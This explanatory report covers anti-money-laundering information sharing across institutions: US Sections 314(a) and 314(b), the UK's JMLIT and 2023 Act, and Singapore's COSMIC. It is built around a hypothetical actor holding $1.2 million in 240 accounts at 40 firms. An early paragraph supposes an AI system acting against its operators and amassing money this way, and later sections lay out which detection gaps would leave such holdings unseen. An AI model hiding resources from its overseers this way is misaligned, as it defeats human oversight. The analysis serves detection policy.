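# Detecting funds spread across many institutions: information sharing and collaborative analytics

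## Why one institution cannot see money spread across many

Anti-money laundering (AML) is the set of rules and practices that firms and authorities use to detect and prevent the handling of criminal proceeds. Banks, payment companies and crypto exchanges do much of this work by checking who their customers are, watching transactions and reporting suspected crime to a government office. Each firm works mostly from its own records, so one actor can control a large total without any single holding standing out, by spreading funds or assets across many accounts at many institutions. This is called dispersed accumulation.

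A single institution has "only a partial view" of transactions, and criminals exploit this by using several institutions at once, according to *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022). The report comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and evaluates countries against them. *Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks, describes much the same problem with institutions monitoring transactions separately. Nobody knows how much money escapes detection this way. *Project Hertha*, a later BIS study, cites a Europol estimate that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit flows, but that figure covers every method of hiding money.

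An AI system that acted against its operators' wishes would need money or computing power, and it could open or direct many accounts at once. The tools that banks and police built to catch money launderers might or might not detect it.

### What a firm's monitoring covers

US bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of federal bank regulators. Its section on the Bank Secrecy Act (the main US AML law), *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, gives a fair picture of ordinary monitoring. Staff refer odd behaviour they notice, and periodic reports list transactions above a chosen dollar figure. In larger banks, software applies rules to the deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine use recorded in the bank's core processing system. One typical filter flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000,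 just under the level at which a US bank must report cash. Another flags repeated transactions of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. More adaptive software compares an account with its own history or with a peer group.

Many of these rules start from a typology, which is a description of a pattern of financial crime. Analysts also use typologies to label training data. A familiar example is structuring, or smurfing, in which someone splits a sum into smaller transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. Another is the money-mule network. A money mule's account receives and passes on someone else's illicit funds, with or without the mule's knowledge.

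However good a firm's software is, it runs only on that firm's data, which covers its own customers and the transfers they send or receive. If a customer sends $5,000 to an account at another bank, the sending bank has a record of the payee but cannot see where the payee sends the money an hour later (the next hop). It also cannot see whether the customer has nine more accounts elsewhere, so it cannot work out the total across all of them.

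US cash rules have the same boundary. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the online code of federal regulations, a bank must add up cash transactions across all its domestic branches. It treats several as one only if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. But the offence of structuring extends beyond a single bank. Guidance from the bank regulators and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US agency that receives reports of suspected financial crime, explains that structuring can take place at one or more institutions, on one or more days and in any amount, and that the total need not pass $10,000 at any single firm (FinCEN, 2025). A person can therefore commit the offence across 40 banks, though none of them has a duty to count transactions at the others. The legal definition also covers only currency,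 so spreading money by electronic transfer is not structuring under US law, whatever the purpose.

### From alert to report

A monitoring alert only prompts a review. In the process FFIEC describes, an investigator compares the flagged activity with what the bank knows about the customer, searches outside sources if necessary, and recommends whether to file a report. A designated officer or committee then decides. If they decide to file, the bank sends a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses such reports (FinCEN in the United States). A SAR is confidential, and a firm must file one when it suspects crime. Some countries call it a suspicious transaction report.

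A US bank must report suspected money laundering once the transactions total at least $5,000. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That period starts when a review finds grounds for suspicion, so the original alert may have come much earlier. The bank does not have to prove a crime, which is law enforcement's job.

BIS cites estimates that 90–95% of alerts are false positives, meaning legitimate activity that a rule flagged by mistake. When a bank closes an alert without reporting, the FIU does not learn of it, and the bank itself may keep little record, because FinCEN has confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file. FinCEN also states that amounts at or near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to report. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, reported in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) that the US Treasury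 was considering higher reporting thresholds and some allowance for how long a bank has known a customer. The volume of useless alerts is a decent reason for these policies, but any increase in the $5,000 threshold would put more small accounts outside the reporting duty.

In the ordinary system, only the financial intelligence unit (FIU) receives reports from many firms. It mainly holds reports of activity that firms found suspicious, along with some routine filings such as the US reports of large cash transactions. It does not normally hold records of transactions that nobody found suspicious.

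### One actor, 240 accounts

Suppose one actor holds $1.2 million in 240 accounts at 40 firms, with six accounts at each firm and $5,000 in each account. The accounts are in different names, some of them those of money mules and others those of invented people or small companies. The money arrived by ordinary transfer over several months, and the six accounts at each firm share no address, phone number or payer.

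A single firm holds $30,000 of the actor's money across six accounts, but nobody there has a reason to add the balances together. The cash rules do not apply to transfers. Each account reaches the $5,000 threshold for a SAR, but the threshold matters only once the firm has grounds for suspicion, and a $5,000 balance alone is not suspicious.

If none of the 40 firms reports anything, the FIU has no SAR about the scheme. If one firm reports one account, the FIU learns of $5,000. Even if every firm reported one of its six accounts, the FIU would have 40 reports on 40 names, covering $200,000, and its analysts would still have to work out that the reports belong together.

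A full view would show 240 accounts and $1.2 million under common control, meaning that the same person, group or system directs accounts under different names. This requires someone who can analyse the records of all 40 firms together, and something in those records that links the accounts, such as a device that opened accounts at several of the firms or payments that trace back through two or three hops to one source. A combined list of balances would not be enough, because it would show 240 holdings of $5,000 among a great many others of about that size. If the actor had used one real name throughout, adding up the balances under that name would have been enough.

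Recall and precision measure how well a method finds such accounts. Recall is the share of illicit accounts that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are illicit. Suppose the 240 accounts are the only illicit ones, and a method flags 600 accounts, of which 180 are the actor's. Its recall is 180 out of 240, or 75%. Its precision is 180 out of 600, or 30%, and 420 innocent customers have come under scrutiny.

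Precision depends heavily on how rare the target accounts are. Suppose the 40 firms have a million accounts between them, and a very good method catches all 240 target accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. That 1% is about 10,000 accounts, so precision is about 2%. In BIS's simulated data for Project Hertha, 1% of accounts were illicit, which the team considered realistic. With 10,000 illicit accounts in the million, the same method would have a precision of about 50%. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the accounts were illicit.

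### What keeps firms from comparing notes

The obvious remedy is for the 40 firms to share information, but several bodies of law restrict this, most directly the secrecy rules for SARs. A US bank may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a report, and FFIEC notes that even the non-existence of a SAR is confidential. Exceptions include sharing the underlying facts with another institution to prepare a joint report. Most countries have a similar ban on "tipping off" the customer. FATF's 2022 report found that participants in early sharing projects were unsure whether passing information to any third party, even another bank, might count as tipping off.

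Liability also discourages banks from sharing information with each other. US law shields a bank from civil suits over what it reports to the authorities, including in joint reports, but a warning to a competitor needs separate legal protection. Without it, a bank that passes on a mistaken suspicion risks a lawsuit from the customer.

Data protection law restricts what firms may do with customer records. Sharing generally needs a lawful basis and must be necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Customer consent seldom serves as that basis, because customers can withdraw it and it is hardly free when a bank requires it to open an account. Bank secrecy laws restrict sharing further in some countries. In the survey behind FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026), around 41% of responding countries indicated that the available legal routes affect how much detail participants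 share. The same report describes firms interpreting the law more cautiously than they need to where regulators have given no clear guidance.

Pooling customer data among a few large banks raises a competition-law concern, because those banks might gain an advantage over smaller rivals or shut them out. Restricting the group also makes it a weak defence, since launderers can move to firms outside it.

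Firms may not share information even when the law allows it. The UK's Criminal Finances Act 2017 lets regulated firms voluntarily exchange information about suspected money laundering, but FATF counts six uses of the provision between 2020 and 2021 and none since. FATF also reports that some private firms elsewhere hold back for fear of exposure and lose interest when authorities give them little feedback. In most countries, sharing between private firms is still the least developed part of the system.

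Some of this caution protects people. If one bank wrongly suspects a customer and 39 others act on its word, the customer may lose access to banking altogether. FATF raised that danger in 2022, along with the possibility that better information would clear customers whose activity had looked strange only because a bank saw part of it.

### Three ways for sharing to start

Lead-driven sharing starts from a suspect or case already known to an authority. Suppose the police arrest one of the money mules and send his name to all 40 firms. One firm finds an account holding $5,000, or a few firms do if he lent his name more than once. If the police instead know the actor's own name, all 40 firms report no match, because none of the accounts is in that name. Investigators can still follow payments from an account they have found to the next account, then send out new names. Each round takes time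 and reaches only accounts that exchanged money with one they already know.

In suspicion-driven sharing, a firm shares information after noticing something suspicious about a particular customer or transaction. In a case the UK supplied to FATF, Bank A saw a customer make a series of large cash deposits and quickly move the money to an account at Bank B. Bank A sent Bank B a warning under a 2023 law. Bank B combined the warning with its own data and identified a network of people and businesses that it judged to be running an underground banking service. More than £10 million had passed through the network, some of it legitimate. Bank B restricted more than £1 million, and law enforcement froze £159,000. Bank B also sent seven warnings to other institutions and wrote a new monitoring rule, which in testing produced over 200 alerts and more than 80 further SARs.

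A government chose to publicise this success, so it doesn't show how often such warnings lead to no result. The case also began with behaviour that one bank could recognise as odd on its own, which the 240 accounts don't show. If a mule grew careless and one firm became suspicious, a warning could expose the accounts that had dealt with his, and perhaps much of the scheme if the actor had moved money between accounts. Accounts that shared no payment or identity detail with his would stay hidden.

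Discovery-driven sharing does not need a suspect to begin. Firms pool data on many customers, most of them not under suspicion, and analysts search it for unnoticed patterns. FATF's nearest term is "pre-suspicion sharing". Of the three, only this one could find the 240 accounts while each still looked ordinary to its own bank. It is also the hardest to reconcile with data protection law, because nearly all the people in the pool have done nothing wrong. Some projects have responded by cutting the number of data fields or by including only transactions by companies and other legal entities, but some private participants told FATF that such cuts reduced or undermined the usefulness of the work. A pool of only company transactions would miss every account that the actor holds in a mule's name. The pool is also limited to the firms that take part, so if ten of the 40 firms join, it contains 60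 of the accounts and $300,000 of the money.

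## Official requests to many firms: the UK taskforce and US Section 314(a)

Lead-driven sharing begins when investigators have a suspect and want to know where that suspect keeps money. If they don't know which banks to ask, they may have to write to a great many, one at a time. The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) shortens the search by bringing investigators together with staff from banks and other firms to work on a case. In the US, Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets investigators have a suspect's name sent to thousands of financial firms at once, and those firms must search their records for it.

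### JMLIT's members and legal basis

The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime, piloted JMLIT in 2015 with the Home Office (the interior ministry), the City of London Police, the banks' trade association and a few financial institutions. According to the NCA's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025), JMLIT has grown from 12 partner organisations to more than 200. The partners now include banks, insurers, telecoms and social media companies, crypto firms, accountants, lawyers and gambling companies. JMLIT is part of the National Economic Crime Centre (NECC), a multi-agency body within the NCA.

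The taskforce's two hundred members are few compared with the more than 90,000 regulated entities reported in the Home Office's *Economic crime information sharing* (2026), a call for evidence on possible reforms. Large banks hold far more accounts than most of those entities, so the taskforce sees more than its membership numbers suggest. But the gap matters when someone deliberately uses small firms. U4's *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, cites an interview with a fintech representative who thought many companies could not take part because they "were considered too small".

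Firms take part voluntarily, under Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Anyone may give the NCA information that serves one of its functions, and the NCA may pass information on for purposes such as preventing or detecting crime. According to the *Explanatory Notes, Crime and Courts Act 2013* (2013), a disclosure under these provisions does not breach a duty of confidence, even if it includes personal banking records. This removes much of the legal risk that discourages banks from discussing customers. Data protection law still applies, and the provisions cover only disclosures to and from the NCA, so they do not by themselves protect a private call between two banks.

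### From an officer's question to the banks and back

Live cases go to JMLIT's Operations Group. *Multi Agency Collaboration*, a set of slides from after the pilot ended in April 2016, describes the group's early weekly meetings at NCA headquarters in London, where vetted staff from 13 banks joined the NCA, the City of London Police, the tax authority and two fraud-prevention bodies. The schedule has since changed to daily communication and monthly tactical meetings, according to FATF.

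Suppose a police officer is investigating a company director for money laundering and knows of only one bank account. The officer refers the case to the National Crime Agency (NCA). The NCA's *Public Private Partnership Team* describes the staff who develop these referrals and authorise them under Section 7. Investigators then brief bank staff in a secure setting. They can identify the director's associates, explain how they think the money moves, and agree with the banks which enquiries to make first.

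Each bank searches its own records. If Bank A finds a payment to an account at Bank B, and Bank B belongs to the group, Bank B's staff can trace the money further without another round of letters. The banks send their answers to the NCA, which passes them to the officer, who may learn of further accounts or of people new to the case. A bank that files a suspicious activity report can add a code reserved for JMLIT cases, which helps the UK's FIU identify the report.

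This exchange produces intelligence, and FATF stresses that such partnerships do not replace the formal procedures for obtaining evidence. To use bank records in court, the officer would normally seek something like a production order, which compels the bank to hand over documents. The Home Office says there must be reasonable grounds to believe the material is likely to be of substantial value. The voluntary exchange helps by showing the officer which banks to name in the application.

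In 2022 the Operations Group helped the Ministry of Defence's police investigate a company suspected of fraud and money laundering over a defence contract. According to U4, the group identified 45 accounts linked to the company that the police had not known about, and the work led to £53 million being frozen. A year later the group supported an investigation into the criminals behind Reveton, ransomware offered as a service to less skilled offenders. The National Crime Agency credits the partnership with finding 11 new subjects and a new bank account. That work helped investigators identify several suspects, including Maksim Silnikau, who was arrested in Spain in 2023 and later extradited to the US. Both investigations started with a company or criminal network that investigators already knew.

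### Expert groups and alerts

Some of JMLIT's work does not deal with individual suspects. In the early design, four expert groups each studied one priority: the funding of terrorism, laundering through trade, corruption (including bribery), and people smuggling and trafficking. A fifth group looked at future threats. The groups worked on typologies and drew their members from the Operations Group and other banks. An alerts function sent assessments and less sensitive intelligence to the whole banking association, particularly to help smaller banks and building societies.

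Public-private threat groups and temporary "cells" now do this kind of work. The NECC issued 13 alerts in the financial year 2025/26, according to the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*. One alert set out how criminals were adding stolen card details to phone wallet apps and exploiting the step that verifies the card, so that financial firms could look for these methods. A specialist on loan from the telecoms regulator led the work, and trade associations and regulators contributed.

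A firm outside the Operations Group can use an alert like this to write a new monitoring rule. It must then find suspicious customers by itself, and it still sees only part of their transactions.

### JMLIT's record

The National Crime Agency (NCA) has published three sets of totals. The figures to the end of 2024 come from its publication *National Economic Crime Centre*, those to July 2025 from its anniversary article, and the latest from the NECC's annual report. The first two periods overlap almost completely, so their figures cannot be added.

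| Outcome | 2015 to 31 December 2024 | 2015 to July 2025 | Financial year 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations supported | not given | over 1,200 | not given |
| Accounts identified | over 10,700 | over 10,000 | 1,638 |
| Accounts closed | over 8,100 | not given | not given |
| New suspects | not given | not given | 326 |
| Arrests | over 391 | over 419 | 105 |
| Legal orders granted partly because of JMLIT | over 1,230 | not given | not given |
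| Money | over £248 million identified and under restraint | over £250 million seized and restrained | £47.2 million identified, restrained, seized or filed for civil recovery |
| Alerts | 100 | over 100 | 13 |

The 10,700 accounts average roughly 1,100 a year, or about nine new accounts for each operation supported. The 1,638 found in 2025/26 were well above the earlier yearly average. The extra accounts are useful to a detective with a difficult case, but their number is small compared with the 866,616 suspicious activity reports that the Home Office counts for the 2025 reporting year. The money is probably spread very unevenly across cases. If the £248 million includes the £53 million from the defence contract, one investigation produced about a fifth of it.

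The yearly money figure is harder to compare with the earlier ones because it includes assets that investigators had only identified. The NCA also counts outcomes that JMLIT generated "directly or indirectly", and U4 found no comprehensive independent evaluation of such partnerships. The totals therefore do not show how many of the arrests would have happened anyway, or how many of the 8,100 closed accounts belonged to people who had done nothing wrong.

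The Operations Group continues alongside a newer project, Data Fusion, which uses the same legal gateway. Data Fusion analyses bulk data from several banks and can identify new targets, so it is not limited to sharing information about existing leads.

### How a Section 314(a) request works

Section 314(a) works through requests rather than meetings, and a FinCEN (2025) fact sheet sets out the procedure. A federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or one from the European Union, submits a request to FinCEN about a person or organisation. The agency must certify that its investigation rests on credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing, and give assurances that it has scrutinised the request internally. FinCEN can also make requests for itself or for other parts of the Treasury.

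Once FinCEN approves a request, it posts the subject's details on a secure portal. Every two weeks, it notifies designated contacts at financial firms that new information is available. The contacts log in to see names, addresses and as much other identifying data as FinCEN can supply, since a common name alone would match many innocent customers.

Each firm must then search for any account that the subject held during the previous 12 months, including closed accounts, and any transaction in the previous six months that did not pass through an account, such as a cash purchase of a money order. The firm has two weeks from the posting date to report a match. FinCEN instructs firms that find nothing not to reply. This spares thousands of firms from sending empty answers, but FinCEN cannot tell from silence alone whether a firm searched properly.

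A match is only a lead, showing that a particular firm has dealt with the subject. To get documents from the firm, the agency needs a subpoena or other legal process and must meet the legal standard for it. A single name might match at six banks, and the agency would then make six separate demands for records.

Use of the procedure has risen sharply. FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests by 2 September 2025, an average of about 360 a year since the programme began in late 2002. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) lists 9,091 by 23 June 2026, of which 8,151 were money-laundering cases and 940 were terrorism cases. In October 2026 ABA Banking Journal reported 9,403 as of 15 September. The total therefore grew by nearly 1,300 in just over a year, more than three times the earlier average rate.

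FinCEN's fact sheet doesn't give the number of matches, or of the subpoenas and other legal process that followed them. The published totals therefore show how often investigators request a search, but not how often a search finds an account or how often that account matters to the case.

### Breadth, depth, speed and confidentiality

Section 314(a) has a much wider reach than JMLIT. A request can reveal an account at a small bank that would never be a member of such a group, and the bank must search its records. JMLIT has members from more kinds of business, including telecoms and social media, but only some of them work on any one case, and any of them may refuse to share information.

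JMLIT allows a deeper search than Section 314(a), under which a firm checks whether its records contain the listed subject. Bank staff who understand a JMLIT case can also look for the suspect's associates, unusual payments or a company that nobody had thought to name. FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary US partnership in which authorities and firms discuss threats, is somewhat closer to JMLIT. It held 14 events in the 2024 fiscal year (FinCEN, 2025), so it meets far less often than the Operations Group.

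JMLIT can also act faster than Section 314(a). Its staff are in daily contact and have provided out-of-hours support during critical incidents. Under Section 314(a), an approved request may wait up to two weeks for the next posting, and firms then have two weeks to answer. An investigator could therefore wait about four weeks to learn where an account is, and longer to get its records. By then the money may have moved several times. The 12-month look-back helps because even an emptied account may have a record of the next payment.

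JMLIT shares case details with a limited number of people, who work under a formal sharing agreement and, in the Operations Group, have passed vetting. A Section 314(a) request gives the subject's name to contacts at thousands of firms, most of which have never dealt with that person, but reveals little about the investigation. In a human-trafficking case that Latvia described to FATF, the country's FIU ordered banks to monitor the suspects' accounts and told each bank only about its own customers. Fewer people see each name this way, but the authorities must already know where the suspects bank.

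### What a name search finds among 240 accounts

The example in the previous section had one actor with $1.2 million in 240 accounts, six at each of 40 firms. If the actor had opened all of them in one real name, and investigators knew that name, Section 314(a) would work very well. If all 40 firms received the request and searched correctly, they would report matches within two weeks of its posting. Investigators could then use legal process to obtain the balances and add them up.

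JMLIT would find less of the money unless all 40 firms took part. If 13 of the firms belonged to the Operations Group, those 13 would hold 78 of the accounts and $390,000. Investigators might trace payments from those accounts to some of the other 27 firms, but the group could not search those firms directly.

But the actor in the example used many names, so a search on one mule's name finds only the accounts in that name. If the mule's bank statements show a payment to a second account, the payment record should already identify the bank that holds it, and investigators can contact that bank directly. A 314(a) request on the second account holder helps only if that person has accounts elsewhere.

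An actor could also exploit the look-back period. An account opened in January 2025 and closed that March would fall outside a search in June 2026, because it closed more than 12 months earlier. Searches would therefore miss many of the older accounts of an actor who replaced them regularly, even if investigators eventually learned the names on them.

The certification rule is a further difficulty because a large hidden holding is not necessarily criminal. If the actor had earned the $1.2 million lawfully and merely concealed who controlled it, an agency might have no credible evidence of money laundering to certify. The UK gateway is somewhat broader, since it covers any function of the NCA, but the agency's work still concerns crime.

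JMLIT would work better than a name search once investigators had found a few of the accounts. They could tell the banks that two of them had been opened on the same device, or had received money from a particular company. Banks that record such details could then search for matching accounts, whatever the customer's name. If accounts at ten member banks had been opened on one device, the taskforce could connect all ten even though each bank knew of only one.

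In 2022, a similar taskforce in Hong Kong ran a pilot aimed at mules who opened accounts at several local banks to launder the proceeds of telephone scams and other fraud. U4 reports that the pilot identified 400 suspicious accounts previously unknown to law enforcement. This is fairly close to the 240-account problem, and it shows that investigators and banks can uncover accounts spread over several institutions. But fraud victims can often tell the police which account they paid into. If nobody lost money to the actor in the example, there would be no victims to give the police an account number.

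An alert without a name might still help if it described something distinctive, such as how the actor recruits mules. An alert about new accounts with balances near $5,000 would match huge numbers of ordinary savers. Without a name or a distinctive detail, the first lead has to come from an informant, a seized phone, another investigation or a bank that notices something odd about a customer.

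## Firms sharing suspicions with each other: US Section 314(b) and Singapore's COSMIC

Suspicion-driven sharing depends on firms' willingness to question or warn each other about a customer. In the US, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from lawsuits when they do this. In Singapore, six large banks exchange information about suspicious customers on a dedicated platform called COSMIC (Collaborative Sharing of Money Laundering/Terrorism Financing Information and Cases). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, runs the platform.

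### The Section 314(b) safe harbour

Unlike the 314(a) name searches, sharing under Section 314(b) is voluntary and no authority starts it. A firm decides whom to contact, and the other firm may decline to answer. Firms that meet certain conditions get protection from liability, called a safe harbour. *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a client alert from the law firm McDermott, explains that this protection covers both sharing the information and not telling the customer about it.

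To qualify, a firm must register with FinCEN and take reasonable steps to check that the other firm has registered too. It may share information only to identify or report possible money laundering or terrorist activity. The recipient may use the information for the same purpose, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to meet its AML duties. Both firms must keep the information secure and confidential. FinCEN (2020) lists mutual funds, insurers and dealers in precious metals among the eligible firms. A foreign firm can qualify only in limited situations.

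Suppose Bank A's software flags a customer who added a new payee in the morning and sent it $9,000 an hour later. The payee's account is at Bank B. Bank A confirms that Bank B has registered, then asks who opened the account, when, and where the money went next. If Bank B answers, Bank A can trace the money one step beyond its own records. Bank B also has a reason to examine the account and may find grounds for a SAR of its own. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* describes both outcomes, and a third in which the recipient never replies and the first bank files a report using only what it already knew.

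SAR secrecy still applies, so a bank can describe the payments to another firm but cannot reveal that it reported them. The exception is a joint SAR, which two or more firms file together and may discuss with each other. Joint SARs are particularly useful when an actor has spread money across institutions, because the FIU receives both ends of a transfer in one report.

### The June 2026 fact sheet

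On 12 June 2026 FinCEN replaced its December 2020 fact sheet on Section 314(b) with one that expressly covers suspected fraud. Money laundering is legally defined as involving the proceeds of crimes on a statutory list called "specified unlawful activity". The list includes mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, so FinCEN treats information about a suspected fraud as information about possible laundering. A firm can share that information without first identifying any laundered proceeds.

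FinCEN's director had already told firms in a December 2020 speech that they could use Section 314(b) for fraud and cybercrime, and that they could do so without first concluding that the activity was suspicious. But according to McDermott, firms remained hesitant to use it for fraud. Another client alert, Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, describes the 2026 document as a significant clarification that leaves the existing rules unchanged.

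Firms may also share information in real time and in any format. The U.S. Department of the Treasury gives examples including surveillance footage, IP addresses, logins from distant places, and signs that several accounts have the same or similar identifying details. Such matches could connect accounts under common control.

A firm can share information even if it has no reason to think that the recipient has a customer, account or transaction connected with that information. McDermott and Morrison Foerster both report that FinCEN confirmed this in the fact sheet. The regulations let a recipient use shared information to decide whether to open an account, so the person concerned may not be its customer yet. A bank that finds an account opened with a forged passport can therefore warn any registered firm about the passport, even if it doesn't know whether the forger has approached that firm.

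No court has tested how far the safe harbour extends. Daniel Stipano, a former US bank regulator, cautions in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the statute covers money laundering and that a court might not accept FinCEN's reading on fraud. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance, and the industry wants the protection written into statute. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many banks, backed FinCEN's position in a letter on 9 July 2026. Sidley's *Beyond AML* concludes that regulators now expect banks to use the provision more widely. McDermott is less sure that examiners will hold banks to this.

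### How many US firms take part

Over 7,200 firms were registered for Section 314(b) in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. They included 4,500 depository institutions (mainly banks and credit unions), 1,700 securities and futures firms and 320 casinos and card clubs. The review doesn't give the number of eligible firms, but 13,887 firms receive Section 314(a) requests. If the two schemes cover roughly the same kinds of firm, about half of those eligible have registered.

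Registration is uneven across the industry. Money services businesses, such as money transmitters and currency exchangers, filed about 1.26 million of the year's 4.8 million SARs, roughly a quarter. But only 380 of these businesses had registered, making up about 5% of all participants. A few very large transmitters may have filed most of those reports, which would make the gap smaller than it looks. Even so, money moved through small transmitters would probably pass through many firms that could not use the safe harbour.

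In the same year, over 65,480 SARs mentioned Section 314(b), about 1.4% of the total, and they came from fewer than a quarter of the registered firms. FinCEN's figures for 2019 imply roughly 15,900 such reports, when just over 7,000 firms were registered. The number of reports has therefore about quadrupled, while the number of registered firms has hardly grown.

It is hard to tell from these numbers how often an exchange helps. A SAR counts as a mention even if the other firm never answered, and an exchange that cleared an innocent customer may not lead to a SAR. FinCEN also looked at 13 SARs from cases that law enforcement agencies had nominated for its 2020 awards. In all 13, another firm's response had helped the investigation, but cases nominated for awards are not a random sample.

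### Associations and shared platforms

Fifteen of the registered participants are associations of financial institutions. An association can share information under the safe harbour alongside its members, so they can use a common platform instead of relying on calls between compliance departments. Jones Day's *FinCEN Broadens Uses of Safe-Harbor Protections for Sharing of Information* (2020) describes how FinCEN's 2020 guidance widened the range of bodies that could act as associations. A technology company that is not a financial institution can operate an association for members that are.

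Besides carrying messages, a platform could compare alerts from all its members, since firms may share the alerts that their monitoring software produces. If three banks had each flagged an account with the same phone number, the platform could connect the three accounts even if none of the banks had asked the others about them. This comes close to discovery-driven sharing, but the comparison includes only activity that at least one bank has already flagged.

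### How COSMIC works

MAS developed COSMIC with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered, and launched it on 1 April 2024. Lawrence Wong (2024), then chairman of MAS, told parliament that it was aimed at criminals who exploit the barriers between banks to open or control accounts at several of them. This is very close to the problem of dispersed accumulation, but COSMIC addresses only part of it.

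According to MAS (2024), the first phase focuses on three risks in commercial banking: the misuse of legal persons, such as shell companies that hide who owns the money; the misuse of trade finance, in which banks lend against shipments of goods; and proliferation financing, or the funding of weapons of mass destruction. A case in FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) shows why trade finance is included. Before COSMIC existed, a trading company's chief financial officer deceived 16 financial institutions over more than $469 million. One bank eventually alerted the police to signs of phantom shipments.

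Banks can use COSMIC to share information about a customer only if the customer shows several "red flags", which are behaviours or features that suggest serious financial crime. A bank can request information from another participant, provide it without a request, or place the customer on a watchlist that alerts the other participants. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, MAS sets a threshold for each of these three ways of sharing and gives the banks the criteria and the list of red flags.

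Suppose a company opened an account at Bank A two months ago as a furniture importer. It receives large payments from businesses unrelated to furniture and sends nearly all the money to Bank B the next day. When Bank A asks for an explanation, the company provides invoices that don't match the payments. If these signs together meet the threshold for a request, Bank A can ask Bank B what it knows about the account that received the money. Bank B might have accepted the company's story because it saw only regular payments from a customer of another large bank.

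Several rules are meant to stop banks from adopting each other's suspicions without checking them. Red flags can have innocent explanations, so MAS requires a bank to ask the customer to explain them as part of its risk assessment, according to Linklaters' *MAS consults on FI-FI Information-Sharing Platform for AML/CFT*. A bank that receives an alert must review the relationship itself and should not close an account based on the alert alone. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform for FIs to Share Information on Customers* describes a binding notice requiring banks to have controls that protect confidentiality and the interests of legitimate customers.

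These rules give customers limited protection. Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* reports that banks do not tell customers when they have been placed on the watchlist. A company may therefore answer one bank's questions about its payments without knowing that five other banks have seen a warning. Section 314(b) protects customers even less, because it does not require a firm to ask for an explanation before acting on what another firm has shared.

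COSMIC holds what its six banks have shared about customers who crossed a threshold. It does not pool the banks' transactions, as a separate Singapore pilot does, and payments between unsuspected customers never enter it. MAS can analyse the shared material from all six banks together to look for networks that no single bank has noticed, and Singapore's FIU also has direct access to it. In the US, firms share information with each other under Section 314(b), and FinCEN generally learns of an exchange only if a firm mentions it in a SAR.

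### COSMIC's first year and its expansion

In COSMIC's first year, the six banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports involving S$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion), according to FATF. They closed 1,152 suspicious accounts and put another 91 customers under closer monitoring because their behaviour did not yet justify a report. *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) also credits the platform with detecting two suspicious networks.

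Singapore's banks filed 59,945 suspicious transaction reports in 2024, so 461 more in a year is an increase of under 1%. These 461 reports involved about S$3.5 million each on average, which fits the platform's focus on companies and trade. The S$1.6 billion is the value of the activity that banks reported, not money that the authorities seized or proved to be criminal. The closures also don't show how many of the 1,152 accounts criminals had used. Some of the accounts' owners may have moved to banks outside the platform. When it proposed COSMIC, MAS foresaw this and planned to watch for such movement and guide the affected banks (Global Compliance News, 2021).

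Sharing on COSMIC is still voluntary, though MAS originally proposed to make it compulsory in some circumstances. FATF recommended expanding COSMIC in its evaluation of Singapore, and the government announced an expansion the day the evaluation was published. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026) says the authorities will include other major banks and allow sharing in "significant cases". According to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026), by August 2026 MAS had set itself two years to finish the work and planned to cover more than the three initial risks. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS is weighing the wider sharing against "undue de-risking", in which banks drop legitimate customers to avoid trouble, a risk that grows as more banks join.

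### The UK's 2023 provisions

The UK gave firms similar protection in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, through sections that came into force on 15 January 2024. Before then, firms worried that sharing customer information could make them liable for breach of confidence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Information sharing by regulated firms* (2024).

Section 188 of the Act covers direct sharing between two firms in the AML-regulated sector. One firm can answer another's request, or it can send a warning after acting against a customer over concerns about economic crime, for example by closing or restricting an account. Section 189 lets certain firms share indirectly, through a third party such as the operator of a database that other firms consult. The warning that helped Bank B uncover the underground banking network, described in the first section of this report,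 was shared under the Act.

"Economic crime" in the Act includes fraud, so British firms don't depend on the reasoning FinCEN uses to bring fraud under Section 314(b). They also don't have to register for a scheme before sharing. But no British authority runs a platform like COSMIC, where it could combine the information firms share. From March to May 2026, the Home Office asked firms for evidence on sharing under this Act and under the little-used 2017 provisions.

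### The 240 accounts when nobody is suspicious

In the 240-account example, the accounts would remain hidden even if all 40 firms joined every available scheme, because no firm has noticed anything wrong. A US firm has no suspicion to share under Section 314(b), a Singapore bank has no red flags to count, and a UK firm has no reason to send a request or a warning.

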